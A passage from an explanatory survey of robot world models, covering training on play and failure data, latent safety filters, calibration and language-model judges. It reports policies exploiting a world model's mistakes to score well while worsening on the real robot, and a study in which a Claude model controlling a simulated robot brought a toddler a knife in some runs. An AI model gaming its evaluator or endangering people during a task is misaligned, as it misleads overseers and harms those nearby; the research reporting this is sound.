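| Larger model, before | 18% | 12.8% |
| Larger model, after | 92% | 12.8% |

The extra training made the models much better at showing normal tasks but did not help them show failures. The fall in the failure score from 48.7% to 23.1% may overstate the damage, because some of the original score was probably luck. A model that completes only 14% of normal tasks will show many failures just because it is bad at the task.

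For this reason, it helps to compare a failing action with a successful one from the same starting point. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts how well an action will turn out on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of simulated tasks, its average prediction was 0.603 for successful actions and 0.601 for failed ones. On a set of longer tasks, it predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for more than 99% of the successes. A model that predicts failure for almost every action will rarely hallucinate success, even if it can't tell which actions will fail.

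### A robot that played for 30 hours

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether play helps. At the start of each episode, a vision-language model receives a camera image of a table and writes a short instruction, such as "Put the carrot in the white bowl." A robot policy then tries to carry it out. The vision-language model also varies the wording, for example by asking for the carrot to go near "the beige container". Unfamiliar wording makes the policy behave less predictably, which is useful here because it leads to more varied contact with the objects.

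Some curiosity rewards send a robot wherever its world model is most uncertain. The researchers decided against this because the signal can be unstable on a real robot and the model would need constant updating. Their system could run for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight. They collected 30 hours of play with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy polar bear, two blocks, and a towel.

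The world model predicts three camera views from the robot's actions. The researchers started with a general video generator and trained it on the DROID robot recordings before adding the play data. Much of the play was repetitive, so they also tried a schedule that increased the share of unusual clips during training. They sorted the clips into five groups by how different they looked from successful demonstrations, and raised the most unusual group from 5% of the sample to 25%.

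For comparison, people steered the same robot by remote control to record six hours of demonstrations and a separate set of human play, in which they handled the objects freely. The researchers tested each model on more than 500 clips of other policies running, which annotators had sorted into successes and five kinds of trouble. The table shows how much the predicted images differed from the real ones, measured by LPIPS, which compares visual features rather than single pixels. Lower scores mean closer predictions.

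| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
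| Robot play, with the schedule | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

The fairest comparison is between six hours of demonstrations and six hours of robot play, because the amount of data can't explain any difference. Play lowered the error by only 2% for successes but by 8 to 18% for the other categories, as we would expect if demonstrations mainly lack failures.

More play data helped less evenly. Increasing it from 6 to 30 hours lowered the error by 13% for successes but by only 3% for missed grasps, and slightly raised it for collisions. With the training schedule, the collision error fell to its lowest value. A robot can thus collect many more hours of play without learning much more about rare events, unless training gives them extra weight.

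LPIPS averages over the whole picture, so a video in which the carrot wrongly ends up in the bowl may barely differ from the real one on this measure. The researchers therefore also looked at the outcomes. In the models trained on human-collected data, hallucinated success was the most common error.

### Which policies will fail?

Yin and colleagues next used each world model to predict how well 18 robot policies would perform. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot and 50 inside each world model, where it received generated images instead of camera images. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88 for the model trained on robot play. The other models' predictions followed the real rates less closely because those models reproduced only a narrow range of failures.

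A correlation of 0.88 means that policies that did well in the model usually did well on the robot, but the predicted success rates could still be wrong. A model that overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points would have a perfect correlation of 1. The rates measured on the robot are also imprecise, since a policy that succeeds half the time could easily succeed in 8 or 12 of 20 attempts.

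A model can also get the number of failures right but the type of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other world models for this error. On simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, the best model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.60 with the rates in the original simulator. For the stage at which each policy failed, such as grasping or placing, its correlation was only 0.05. Rerunning the simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance doesn't explain the gap. In a task with blocks of different sizes, one policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of its attempts in the simulator. In one model's predictions, this figure was 6%, and most of the failures happened when the robot put a block down.

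This matters for harm because failing to pick up a mug and dropping it from a height both count as failures. Yin and colleagues compared types of failure for several of their policies, and their model's predictions broadly matched what happened. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the correlation over all 18 policies.

*WorldFailBench* also tested small changes to a scene that make a policy much less reliable. In 95.2% of comparisons, the world models underestimated the effect. For example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven models predicted any fall, and each predicted just 20 percentage points. A robot relying on such a model would get little warning that it was close to the limit of what it could handle.

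### Training inside the model

If a world model predicts failures well enough, a policy can practise inside it without breaking anything. Yin and colleagues started with policies trained on at most ten demonstrations. A small network, also trained on demonstrations, estimated the robot's progress, and the policy earned a reward whenever that estimate increased. On two tasks, practice inside the play-trained model raised success on the real robot by up to 65%. The paper gives this as the gain over the original policy in one passage and over practice inside a rival model in another, so the figure is hard to interpret.

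Practice inside the demonstration-trained model helped less and became unstable. The policy drifted towards movements that the model wrongly scored as successes, and its real success rate fell. Prolonged practice inside the play-trained model carried the same risk, since a policy could learn to exploit the model's mistakes and get worse on the real robot while its score in the model rose. The researchers recommend stopping early and checking progress on the real robot.

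Liu and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained a robot to push a cube into a dustpan. After one round of practice, the robot tended to move in front of the cube, which the model wrongly treated as good behaviour. They added recordings of the new policy's real attempts to the world model's training data and ran a second round. The success rate in real attempts rose from 26.7% with the original policy to 40% after the first round and 53.3% after the second.

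### How much of this was play?

PlayWorld is good evidence that varied robot experience improves a world model's predictions of failure. It is weaker evidence about what play can teach by itself, because the model had already learned a good deal from general video and the DROID recordings, and the researchers did not test a model trained only on play.

The play was also constrained. Most instructions were for sensible tasks such as putting one object on another, and the policy had learned its skills from earlier robot data. Software limited the robot's joint movements, and the vision-language model instructed the robot to bring back any object that moved towards the edge of the workspace. These limits kept the system running overnight, but they also removed most of the experience relevant to a mug near the edge of a table.

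The results for human play are the hardest to reconcile. Human play improved on demonstrations in every category of problem in the table, but it gave the worst predictions of policy performance and often produced blurry images. Yin and colleagues suggest that people produced the wrong kind of variety, in situations that robot policies rarely encounter.

Human play did much better in a simulated study. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, adapted a world model to ten new tasks, using 50 runs per task from different sources. They then planned with the model and scored the results from 0 to 1:

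| Source of the new runs | Task score |
|---|---|
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random movement | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 0.390 |

Human play also led to better video predictions than any other single source, but it had an advantage because half of the test videos were human play. The task scores don't have this problem. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results disagree, but they show that it is hard to predict how useful data will be just from knowing that they came from play. Their usefulness depends on whether the play covers the situations in which someone will later use the model.

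Hansen and Wang argue that world models hallucinate mainly because their training data covers some situations poorly. In their simulations, errors were concentrated in situations that the data rarely included, and signals from inside the model could predict where they would occur. This fits PlayWorld's comparison of two six-hour datasets. The training loss still matters, because it can give almost no weight to an event that the data includes.

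None of these experiments tested harm to people. The failures in PlayWorld were missed grasps, slides, slips, collisions and badly folded towels. The table held nothing hot or fragile and nobody was within reach, so the model's better predictions of a slipping carrot are little evidence about whether it could learn to predict a scald.

### Making the robot fail on purpose

Play produces failures by accident, but researchers can also produce them deliberately. Liu and colleagues collected near-misses, in which the robot narrowly fails a task because of a small error in position. When they left the near-misses out of the training data, the share of generated videos with the right outcome fell from about 90% to between 54% and 66%.

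*Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published in November, applies this idea on a larger scale. It uses about 62,000 simulated grasps, most of them successful grasps altered so that the gripper was in the wrong place, at the wrong angle, or closed at the wrong time. The simulator also records exactly where each object goes.

Before this training, the five models they tested were remarkably poor at predicting how objects move. The best had an error only 10.4% lower than that of a static picture, and two did worse than the picture. The researchers then trained several models in two ways. One used only the new data. The other also changed the loss, giving extra weight to the region around the object and training the model to follow points on its surface. For a model called Cosmos3 Nano, the average error in the object's position was:

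| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| None on the new data | 9.07 pixels |
| New data, ordinary loss | 6.81 pixels |
| New data, changed loss | 6.51 pixels |

Most of the improvement came from the data. The changed loss, which partly addresses smallness, reduced the remaining error by another 4%. The failures in the data explain only part of its benefit. In a smaller experiment, training only on successful grasps lowered the error to 7.70, and replacing half of those grasps with failed ones lowered it further to 7.06. About two-thirds of the total reduction was therefore achieved without any failures, probably because the model was adapting to the simulator.

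Training on failures helped most with clips in which the gripper closed but failed to hold the object, cutting the error from 12.78 to 10.48 pixels. When the gripper held the object, the error rose slightly, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels. The full training also made the model better at predicting how the results of two different actions would differ. Before that training, the model had been worse at this than a static picture.

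The method did not work for every model. DreamDojo's error in object position rose from 9.57 to 11.62 pixels, although its predictions of the gripper improved. On real videos, Zhao and colleagues measured only image quality, which improved a little for Cosmos3 Nano, and they did not use any of the models to control a robot. PlayWorld has less data and no exact record of where objects went. But the failures in its data involved real friction and towels, and its predictions agreed with results on a real robot. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same tasks.

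The choice of failures may matter as much as their number. Xu and colleagues altered successful demonstrations, ran the altered actions, and trained Cosmos Policy on the results, including those that still succeeded. Of 484 failing actions in simulation, the share predicted to succeed fell from 80% to 30%, although repeat training runs gave figures as high as 43%. In real-robot tests with a video model, the number of failing actions predicted to succeed fell from 27 out of 30 to 10 out of 30.

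They also compared training on 140 failures made in this way with training on 140 that a robot policy had produced by itself. The model's average prediction was only 0.014 higher for successful actions than for failing ones after training on the policy's own failures, and 0.124 higher after training on the altered demonstrations. A likely reason is that each altered action has a successful partner that begins in exactly the same way, so the model can't tell the outcomes apart without using the action. Play seldom produces such pairs. However, the test failures were made with the same kinds of alteration, which favoured the model trained on altered demonstrations.

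The repaired model predicted failure more often, including for 38% of successful actions, up from 31%. Better predictions also did not lead to better control. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions. In a simulated kitchen, training it on failed grasps cut its success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17.

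## Can a robot use its learned model to avoid harm?

A safety filter checks each action that a robot's task controller proposes and replaces the dangerous ones. It leaves the controller itself unchanged, unlike the extra training that Cosmos Policy received. Engineers have long built such filters from hand-written equations, mostly to prevent collisions, but it is very hard to write an equation for spilled coffee. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a latent safety filter, which checks the actions inside a world model.

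### From a prediction to a veto

Suppose the coffee robot's controller proposes a push. The filter works in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the camera images into a latent state.
2. The world model predicts the latent state that the push would lead to.
3. A trained network gives the predicted state a safety value, which measures how close the robot would come to harm from there on, even if it did its best to avoid it.
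4. If the value is above a threshold, the robot makes the push. If not, a backup policy takes over and carries out the safest action it can find.

The safety value builds on a safety classifier, which gives each latent state a score $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The score alone would come too late, because a mug sliding fast towards the edge of a table hasn't spilled anything yet. The value $V$ therefore looks ahead, using the world model's predictor $F$:

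$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a} V(F(z,a))\right\}$$

The value of a state is the lower of its own score and the value of the best state the robot can reach from it. Harm at any later point therefore lowers the value, and nothing that happens afterwards can raise it. Using the best reachable state means assuming that the robot will choose its safest action from then on.

In this example, the robot can choose between a hard push and a gentle one. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume it has a choice only at the third step and nothing changes after that.

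| Classifier's score | Hard push | Gentle push |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| After two steps | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After three steps, if the arm stops the mug | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| After three steps, if the arm keeps pushing | −0.9 | −0.9 |

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. After the hard push, stopping the mug spills coffee, and continuing to push knocks the mug to the floor. The better of these outcomes scores −0.4, so the value after two steps is min(0.2, −0.4) = −0.4, and the value after one step is min(0.7, −0.4) = −0.4. After the gentle push, the arm can still stop the mug safely, so the value is min(0.6, 0.5) = 0.5 after two steps and min(0.7, 0.5) = 0.5 after one. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter blocks the hard push and allows the gentle one, although the classifier scores both at 0.7 after the first step.

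A real robot has too many states and actions for such a table, so a network learns to estimate the value by training inside rollouts, and the backup policy learns at the same time. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a failed run of 28 steps, the classifier flagged only the last image, where the red blocks had fallen. The value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip and the robot could no longer keep them from falling. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

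### An open bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues then put a filter on a real robot arm that handled an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of the arm moving at random, 150 of a person using it to lift the bag safely, and 150 of a person using it to lift the bag and spill the sweets. They labelled the visible spills by hand. The random movement is close to play, but people staged the spills and decided that spills were failures. People played a similar role in developing the other filters in this section, so these experiments test whether a model can predict a harm that people have defined, not whether a robot can discover one through play.

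The filter stopped an operator who tried to yank the bag up by its closed end, but let the operator lift it by the open end. It also helped a controller that had learned to lift the wrong end because its demonstrations used a bag sealed on the inside. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts on its own and in 4 with the filter. In 3 of those 4, only one Skittle fell out.

The filter worked just as well with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black tablecloth. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and more papery. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to Skittles bags, but the predictor had only learned how a Skittles bag moves. Gaps in training can also make a filter needlessly cautious. When a simulated car's training data contained no right turns, its filter treated a crash as unavoidable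 if only a right turn could prevent it.

They conclude that a filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the model needs some examples of unsafe outcomes in its training data. Most robot play uses soft toys and limits on force, so it would provide very few.

### How an error reaches a decision

Wang and colleagues trace how a world model's error can lead to harm. An error in the latent state leads to a wrong prediction, which changes the estimated cost of a plan, then the ranking of the plans, then the action, and finally what happens to somebody. Errors can also enter later in this chain, for example through a badly chosen cost function. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are allowed or which one ranks as safest. Whether an error is decision-critical depends on both the model and the plans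 being compared, so an average over test clips isn't enough to determine it.

The robot's actions also determine what it records next, so a filter that prevents nearly every spill will leave the world model with few new spills to learn from.

### Wax that looks the same hot or warm

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied the start of this chain, where the robot's sensors miss something important. In one experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax counted as overheated above 72°C, and the right response was to lift the pan. The task controller kept the pan in place, so only the filter could prevent overheating.

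The researchers trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on camera and thermal images, using 180 recordings in which a person raised and lowered the pan. The safety labels were generated automatically from the thermal images. In 20 trials, the filter with thermal input always lifted the pan in time, while the camera-only filter failed in 85% of its trials.

Surprisingly, the camera-only filter often took over well before the wax overheated, but its backup policy then left the pan on the hotplate. In one example, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would end in overheating. A backup policy trained on predictions like this is unlikely to learn to lift the pan.

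Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, meaning that the model's inputs do not reveal whether harm is occurring now. They measure it by how much of the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$ disappears once the observation $X$ is known:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

A score of 0 means the observation reveals nothing about safety, and 1 means it reveals everything. The score was estimated with a linear probe on the encoder's output.

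| Measure | Camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uncertainty removed | 0.221 | 0.801 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.870 | 0.969 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.626 | 0.983 |

The camera can't measure heat, and its 87% accuracy may largely reflect how often the wax is safe. If the wax is safe in 85 out of 100 images, a probe that always answers "safe" is right 85% of the time without using the image. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe images and its accuracy on unsafe ones, would be 50%, and its score on the information measure would be 0. The camera's balanced accuracy is only 62.6%, and the difference between the sensors is even clearer in the information measure. These figures are rough because only about four recordings remained for the final evaluation, and they are minimum estimates because the probe is linear.

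Kim and colleagues found a cheaper solution than fitting every robot with a thermal camera. They gave a third model only ordinary camera images as input, but trained it to predict thermal images too. Using this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The camera images still contained hardly any information about temperature, and the measure for this model was only 0.15. The model probably got better at predicting the effect of lifting instead. Lifting reduces the danger at any temperature, so the backup policy can learn to lift without measuring the wax's temperature. But the filter still can't detect when lifting is needed. On a brightness scale where 0.75 counted as overheated, it took over at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter with thermal input. Taking over this early would annoy a cook, but it would keep the wax from burning.

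### Rice in an opaque bottle

The other experiment involved an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can record spilled rice but can't show whether the bottle contains any. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap, because the harm is visible once it occurs but can't be foreseen from the inputs. They compared a camera-only world model with one that also received data from a touch sensor on the robot's finger. Both learned from 650 recordings of tilting and pouring, half of them with an empty bottle.

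Most of the usual tests would not have revealed the problem. The camera images removed 96.2% of the uncertainty about whether rice had spilled, and adding touch raised this only to 96.8%. When predicting 16 steps ahead, the model without touch classified 98.2% of outcomes correctly, and the model with touch 98.5%. The difference appeared only in the cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in about three-quarters of those.

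Over 50 trials of pouring from a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that went on to cause a spill. The model with touch made this mistake once.

The filter in this experiment is simpler than the one for the wax. It runs the model through the next 16 actions, finds the highest predicted probability of a spill, and switches to a prepared backup plan if that probability reaches a threshold. A simple repair is therefore to lower the threshold. The researchers used the predictions for the 50 real spills to set each filter's threshold low enough that only about 12% of such spills would get past it.

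| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stopping | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottle: robot spilled rice | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: robot allowed to pour | 18% | 60% |

Adjusting the threshold made the camera-only filter as safe as the other one, but the filter then blocked 82% of harmless pours. It still couldn't distinguish which bottles were full, so it had to treat nearly every bottle as full.

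This repair, called conformal calibration, also requires a supply of accidents. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, state how many. To guarantee that a filter accepts a dangerous action with probability at most $\delta$, the number of dangerous examples $n$ must satisfy:

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\delta} - 1$$

Eight spills are enough for a guarantee at 12%, but the researchers would need 999 for a guarantee at one in a thousand. Collecting that many examples would be tedious with spilled rice and unacceptable if each one meant scalding a child. The researchers could use simulations or heated dummies instead, but the guarantee holds only if the examples come from the same distribution as the dangers the robot will meet.

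### An obstacle in plain view

Temperature was missing from the camera images, so the encoder could not capture it. Mootz and colleagues found that a world model can also lose information about a hazard that is clearly visible. They trained on 3,000 episodes of random pushes on a ball in a simulated maze, which is close to the simplest kind of play. In each episode, a block was in a random part of the maze. An action counted as dangerous if the ball would touch a wall or the block even if it braked immediately afterwards.

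The researchers then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. They trained the world model without safety labels and put a classifier on top of its latent state. The resulting filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. It refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The latent state no longer represented the block, even though the block was visible in the camera image.

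The researchers compared this design with two others. One added the safety labels to the world model's training. The other left the world model unchanged and gave the filter its own encoder, trained only on the labels. They set all three filters to miss about 2% of dangerous actions overall.

| Latent state used by the filter | Pairs separated | Dangers from the block missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
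|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The filter on the plain world model missed 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, which met its target, but it missed 15.3% of those that involved the block. Only a small share of the dangerous actions involved the block, so these misses had little effect on the overall rate. A robot could similarly meet an overall target for accidents while missing most of those that involve a child, if nearly all accidents involve furniture.

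They also explain why losing the block makes a filter refuse safe actions. Suppose ten recorded pushes look alike in the latent state, and two of them led to a collision. A filter that treats all ten the same must refuse them all to avoid those two. When Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions, 96 to 97% of the safe actions on the plain world model shared a group with a dangerous one, compared with 44 to 46% for the separate encoder. Real filters refused far fewer safe actions because they can make finer distinctions within a group.

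The separate encoder is encouraging because a robot can keep the world model it learned through play and add the encoder later to recognize danger. But the encoder can learn only the dangers in its labels, and it let the ball hit a wall more often than the other two filters did. The comparison also covers only one maze and one type of world model.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

No set of labels will cover every hazard, and a model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to stay out of a purple zone it had never entered in training. When the world model simulated a path into the zone, the next predicted image showed the car safe somewhere else. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive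 in.

Their system, UNISafe, uses an ensemble of predictors and measures how much they disagree about the result of an action. If $u$ is the disagreement and $\epsilon$ the highest acceptable level, the safety score becomes:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant that sets the scale. When $u$ is larger than $\epsilon$, the score is negative whatever the classifier's output. Plan2Explore rewards a robot for finding similar disagreement during play, so a robot could use disagreement to seek out unfamiliar situations in a playroom and to avoid them in a kitchen. Seo and colleagues also suggest using their measure as a reward for exploration.

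They tested the filter in simulation on a robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar situations only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |

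The system in the third row learned only from successful runs, yet it did about as well as the filter trained with examples of failure. This is encouraging for avoiding harms that nobody would stage for training, although the two sources of caution worked best together. UNISafe had a lower failure rate, but it overrode the controller about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the filter that used only known failures.

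Disagreement within an ensemble of predictors is a useful warning only if the predictors disagree when they are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, put a slippery patch in the path of a simulated car that made it go 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's predictions were all wrong in the same way, so the disagreement stayed low until the car crashed.

Their filter, published in September 2026, uses the prediction error itself. After each action, it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder produces from the new image. From the recent errors, it works out a radius $q$ and takes the worst safety value within that distance of the next prediction:

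$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

Suppose the next state has a predicted value of 0.5, and the value can fall by 0.1 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 1, the worst value is 0.4, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 allows the action. If the prediction errors grow and the radius rises to 3, the worst value is 0.2, and the filter overrides the action. The radius shrinks again when the predictions improve. At the start, when few prediction errors have been recorded, the filter uses the largest radius allowed.

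A real robot had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded attempts that had missed and counted how many misses each filter prevented. When the robot suddenly jerked the dustpan, their filter and UNISafe both prevented many misses, while a plain latent safety filter prevented few. When the world model received delayed camera images, the best competing filter prevented half as many as theirs. In a simulated task with a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures under changed conditions, but it often stalled because it treated so much as unfamiliar.

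The new method can make the robot more careful only after detecting a prediction error. That works for a slippery floor, where the error builds up over several steps before the crash, but it would not work if the first sign of trouble were the mug breaking. It also would not help with an estimation gap, because a model that never predicts temperature produces no temperature errors to detect.

All these filters guard against failures that someone specified before training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that lets a user change which outcome to avoid while the robot is running, by supplying an image of that outcome. During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden outcome. This makes it easier to guard against a new harm, but a person still has to choose the image.

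### Tests that involve people

The filters tested so far have protected wax, rice, sweets, blocks, a vase and a tomato. Most tests involving hazards to people have used a different kind of system, large models trained on text and images, which can at least describe an injury.

The best-known tests belong to Google DeepMind's ASIMOV series. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which was built from injury reports collected by about 100 US hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to choose the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity, and predict whether a proposed action would raise or lower the risk. Other questions use generated videos of accidents.

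The three leading models of September 2025 named the right injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. The best score on the effect of an action was only 74%. The models also did worse on video than on text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. When asked for the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos. An error of half a second may be acceptable when a child is walking towards a stove, but a mug falls from a table in less time than that.

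All of these models have successors, but recognising danger in a written description still doesn't guarantee safe action. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. They reported that the models were nearly always safe when the situation was described in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the current Claude models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a home.

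A language model can explain why toddlers shouldn't have knives, but may fail to track where the toddler is. The coffee robot had almost the opposite problem, because nothing in its predictions marked a burn as bad. Combining a language model with a world model is an obvious idea, but the system would still depend on the world model to include the child in its predictions.

In *ROBOSHACKLES*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that control robots directly. Since nobody can film robots injuring people for a dataset, they took images from the DROID robot recordings, edited in hazards such as a knife beside a hand, and generated videos of what might follow. Some of the harm is indirect, as when a robot turns on a tap over a full sink. Extra training on these videos, mixed with ordinary safe ones, cut one model's rate of unsafe actions from 98.92% to 9.67%.

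The apparently large improvement is on a test that counts any noticeable movement in a hazardous scene as unsafe. A robot would therefore get a perfect score by never moving and would fail if it moved the knife away from the hand. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse in scenes of this kind, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can predict what its actions would do.

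Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a commercial model, released in July 2026, that monitors live video for spills and slips during a task. The model is closer to the classifier in a latent safety filter than to the safety value, because it detects a spill that has already begun. In the model card, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to rely on its robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. A robot pushing hot coffee around near a child would be one such case.

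## How could a model learn which outcomes matter to people?

Even a perfect world model would not mark coffee on a child's forearm as worse than a mug standing safely on the table, so something else has to score its predictions. Write $J$ for a function that gives each rollout a harm score. The planner then chooses the action with the lowest score:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a J(\hat{z}_{t+1}, \ldots, \hat{z}_{t+n})$$

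The world model predicts the states $\hat{z}$, which depend on the action, but it doesn't supply $J$. Wang and colleagues treat prediction and evaluation as separate stages for this reason. Researchers have tried to get $J$ from people's labels and reactions, from language models, and from penalties that a programmer writes in advance.

### Learning from labels

The safety classifiers in latent safety filters learn $J$ from labels. A classifier can accurately separate safe states from unsafe ones but still be little help in choosing an action.

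In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) trained six similar classifiers, called critics, on simulated robot tasks. At each of 46,202 moments, a robot policy proposed 16 candidate movements, and the simulator labelled which would break a safety rule. Five critics received the situation and the proposed movement, while the sixth received only the situation. Bolla measured how often each critic scored an unsafe case as more dangerous than a safe one, where guessing would give 0.5.

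| | Critics that received the movement | Critic that received only the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing cases from different moments | 0.778 to 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Comparing movements at the same moment | 0.551 to 0.560 | 0.5 |

The critics had learned to recognise dangerous situations, but could barely tell which movement would be safe in one. A robot holding hot coffee above a child needs to choose a safe movement, not just recognise the danger. Only 1,641 of the training moments included both safe and unsafe candidate movements, so labelling more moments like these might help.

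Another weakness of labels is that they don't record the reason for a judgment. If a person marks "gripper holds the cup by the handle" as good, the classifier can't learn from that label whether handles are good because they keep fingers out of the water or because they are easy to grip. Without the reason, it may misjudge which grip is good when the job changes.

### Asking a language model about the rollout

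Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, tested an alternative called FOREWARN, which gives a vision-language model the job of judging:

1. The robot's controller proposes 100 plans, and the system groups them into six.
2. A world model predicts the latent states that each of the six would lead to.
3. The vision-language model turns each prediction into a sentence, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
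4. The same model reads the six sentences along with the user's instruction, and picks a plan.

A vision-language model can't read another model's latent states without training, so the researchers wrote descriptions of recorded attempts and trained it to produce those descriptions from the latent states. People still have to write the labels, but the labels now describe what happened, and the judgement of whether it was good comes later.

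The FOREWARN paper compares its method with a classifier that learned to tell success from failure using the same world model's latent states. It tests both on the original instructions and then on changed ones. In the original cup task, the robot was serving water to a guest, so it was supposed to hold the cup by the handle. In the changed version, the handle was covered in oil, so the rim was the safe place to hold it. The other tasks, with a bag of chips and a fork, changed in similar ways.

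| Share of trials that succeeded | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, no check on plans | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Original instructions, classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Original instructions, FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| New instructions, no check on plans | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| New instructions, classifier | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| New instructions, FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 60% |

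With 20 trials per result, small differences mean little, but the classifier's drop in performance was large. It did worse than no check, presumably because it kept choosing grips that had been right before. The language model could infer from general knowledge that an oily handle is slippery.

The language model needed the world model to describe outcomes accurately. When the researchers trained the same language model to describe outcomes directly from the proposed movements, without a rollout, its descriptions were right 37% of the time for the cup and 36% for the bag, compared with 87% and 75% for FOREWARN. FOREWARN therefore has the weaknesses of both models. Wu and colleagues trace most of its failures to imprecise predictions by the world model. The language model's descriptions are also limited by its training. *RxBrain* (2026) points out that generative world models do not naturally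 provide a way to inspect imagined scenes in words. A model has to be trained to describe them, and training on descriptions of grips gives it no examples of how to describe burns.

The judge can also be overconfident, guessing what a user means when it should ask for clarification. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) found that FOREWARN raised success at a cup-sorting task by 45 percentage points when the instruction was clear, such as "can you move it to the dirty bin?", but by only 15 points when it was vague, such as "move the cup to a bin".

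In their repair, the model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning $\theta$, and then judges the options $y$ under each one. With $L$ for the instruction:

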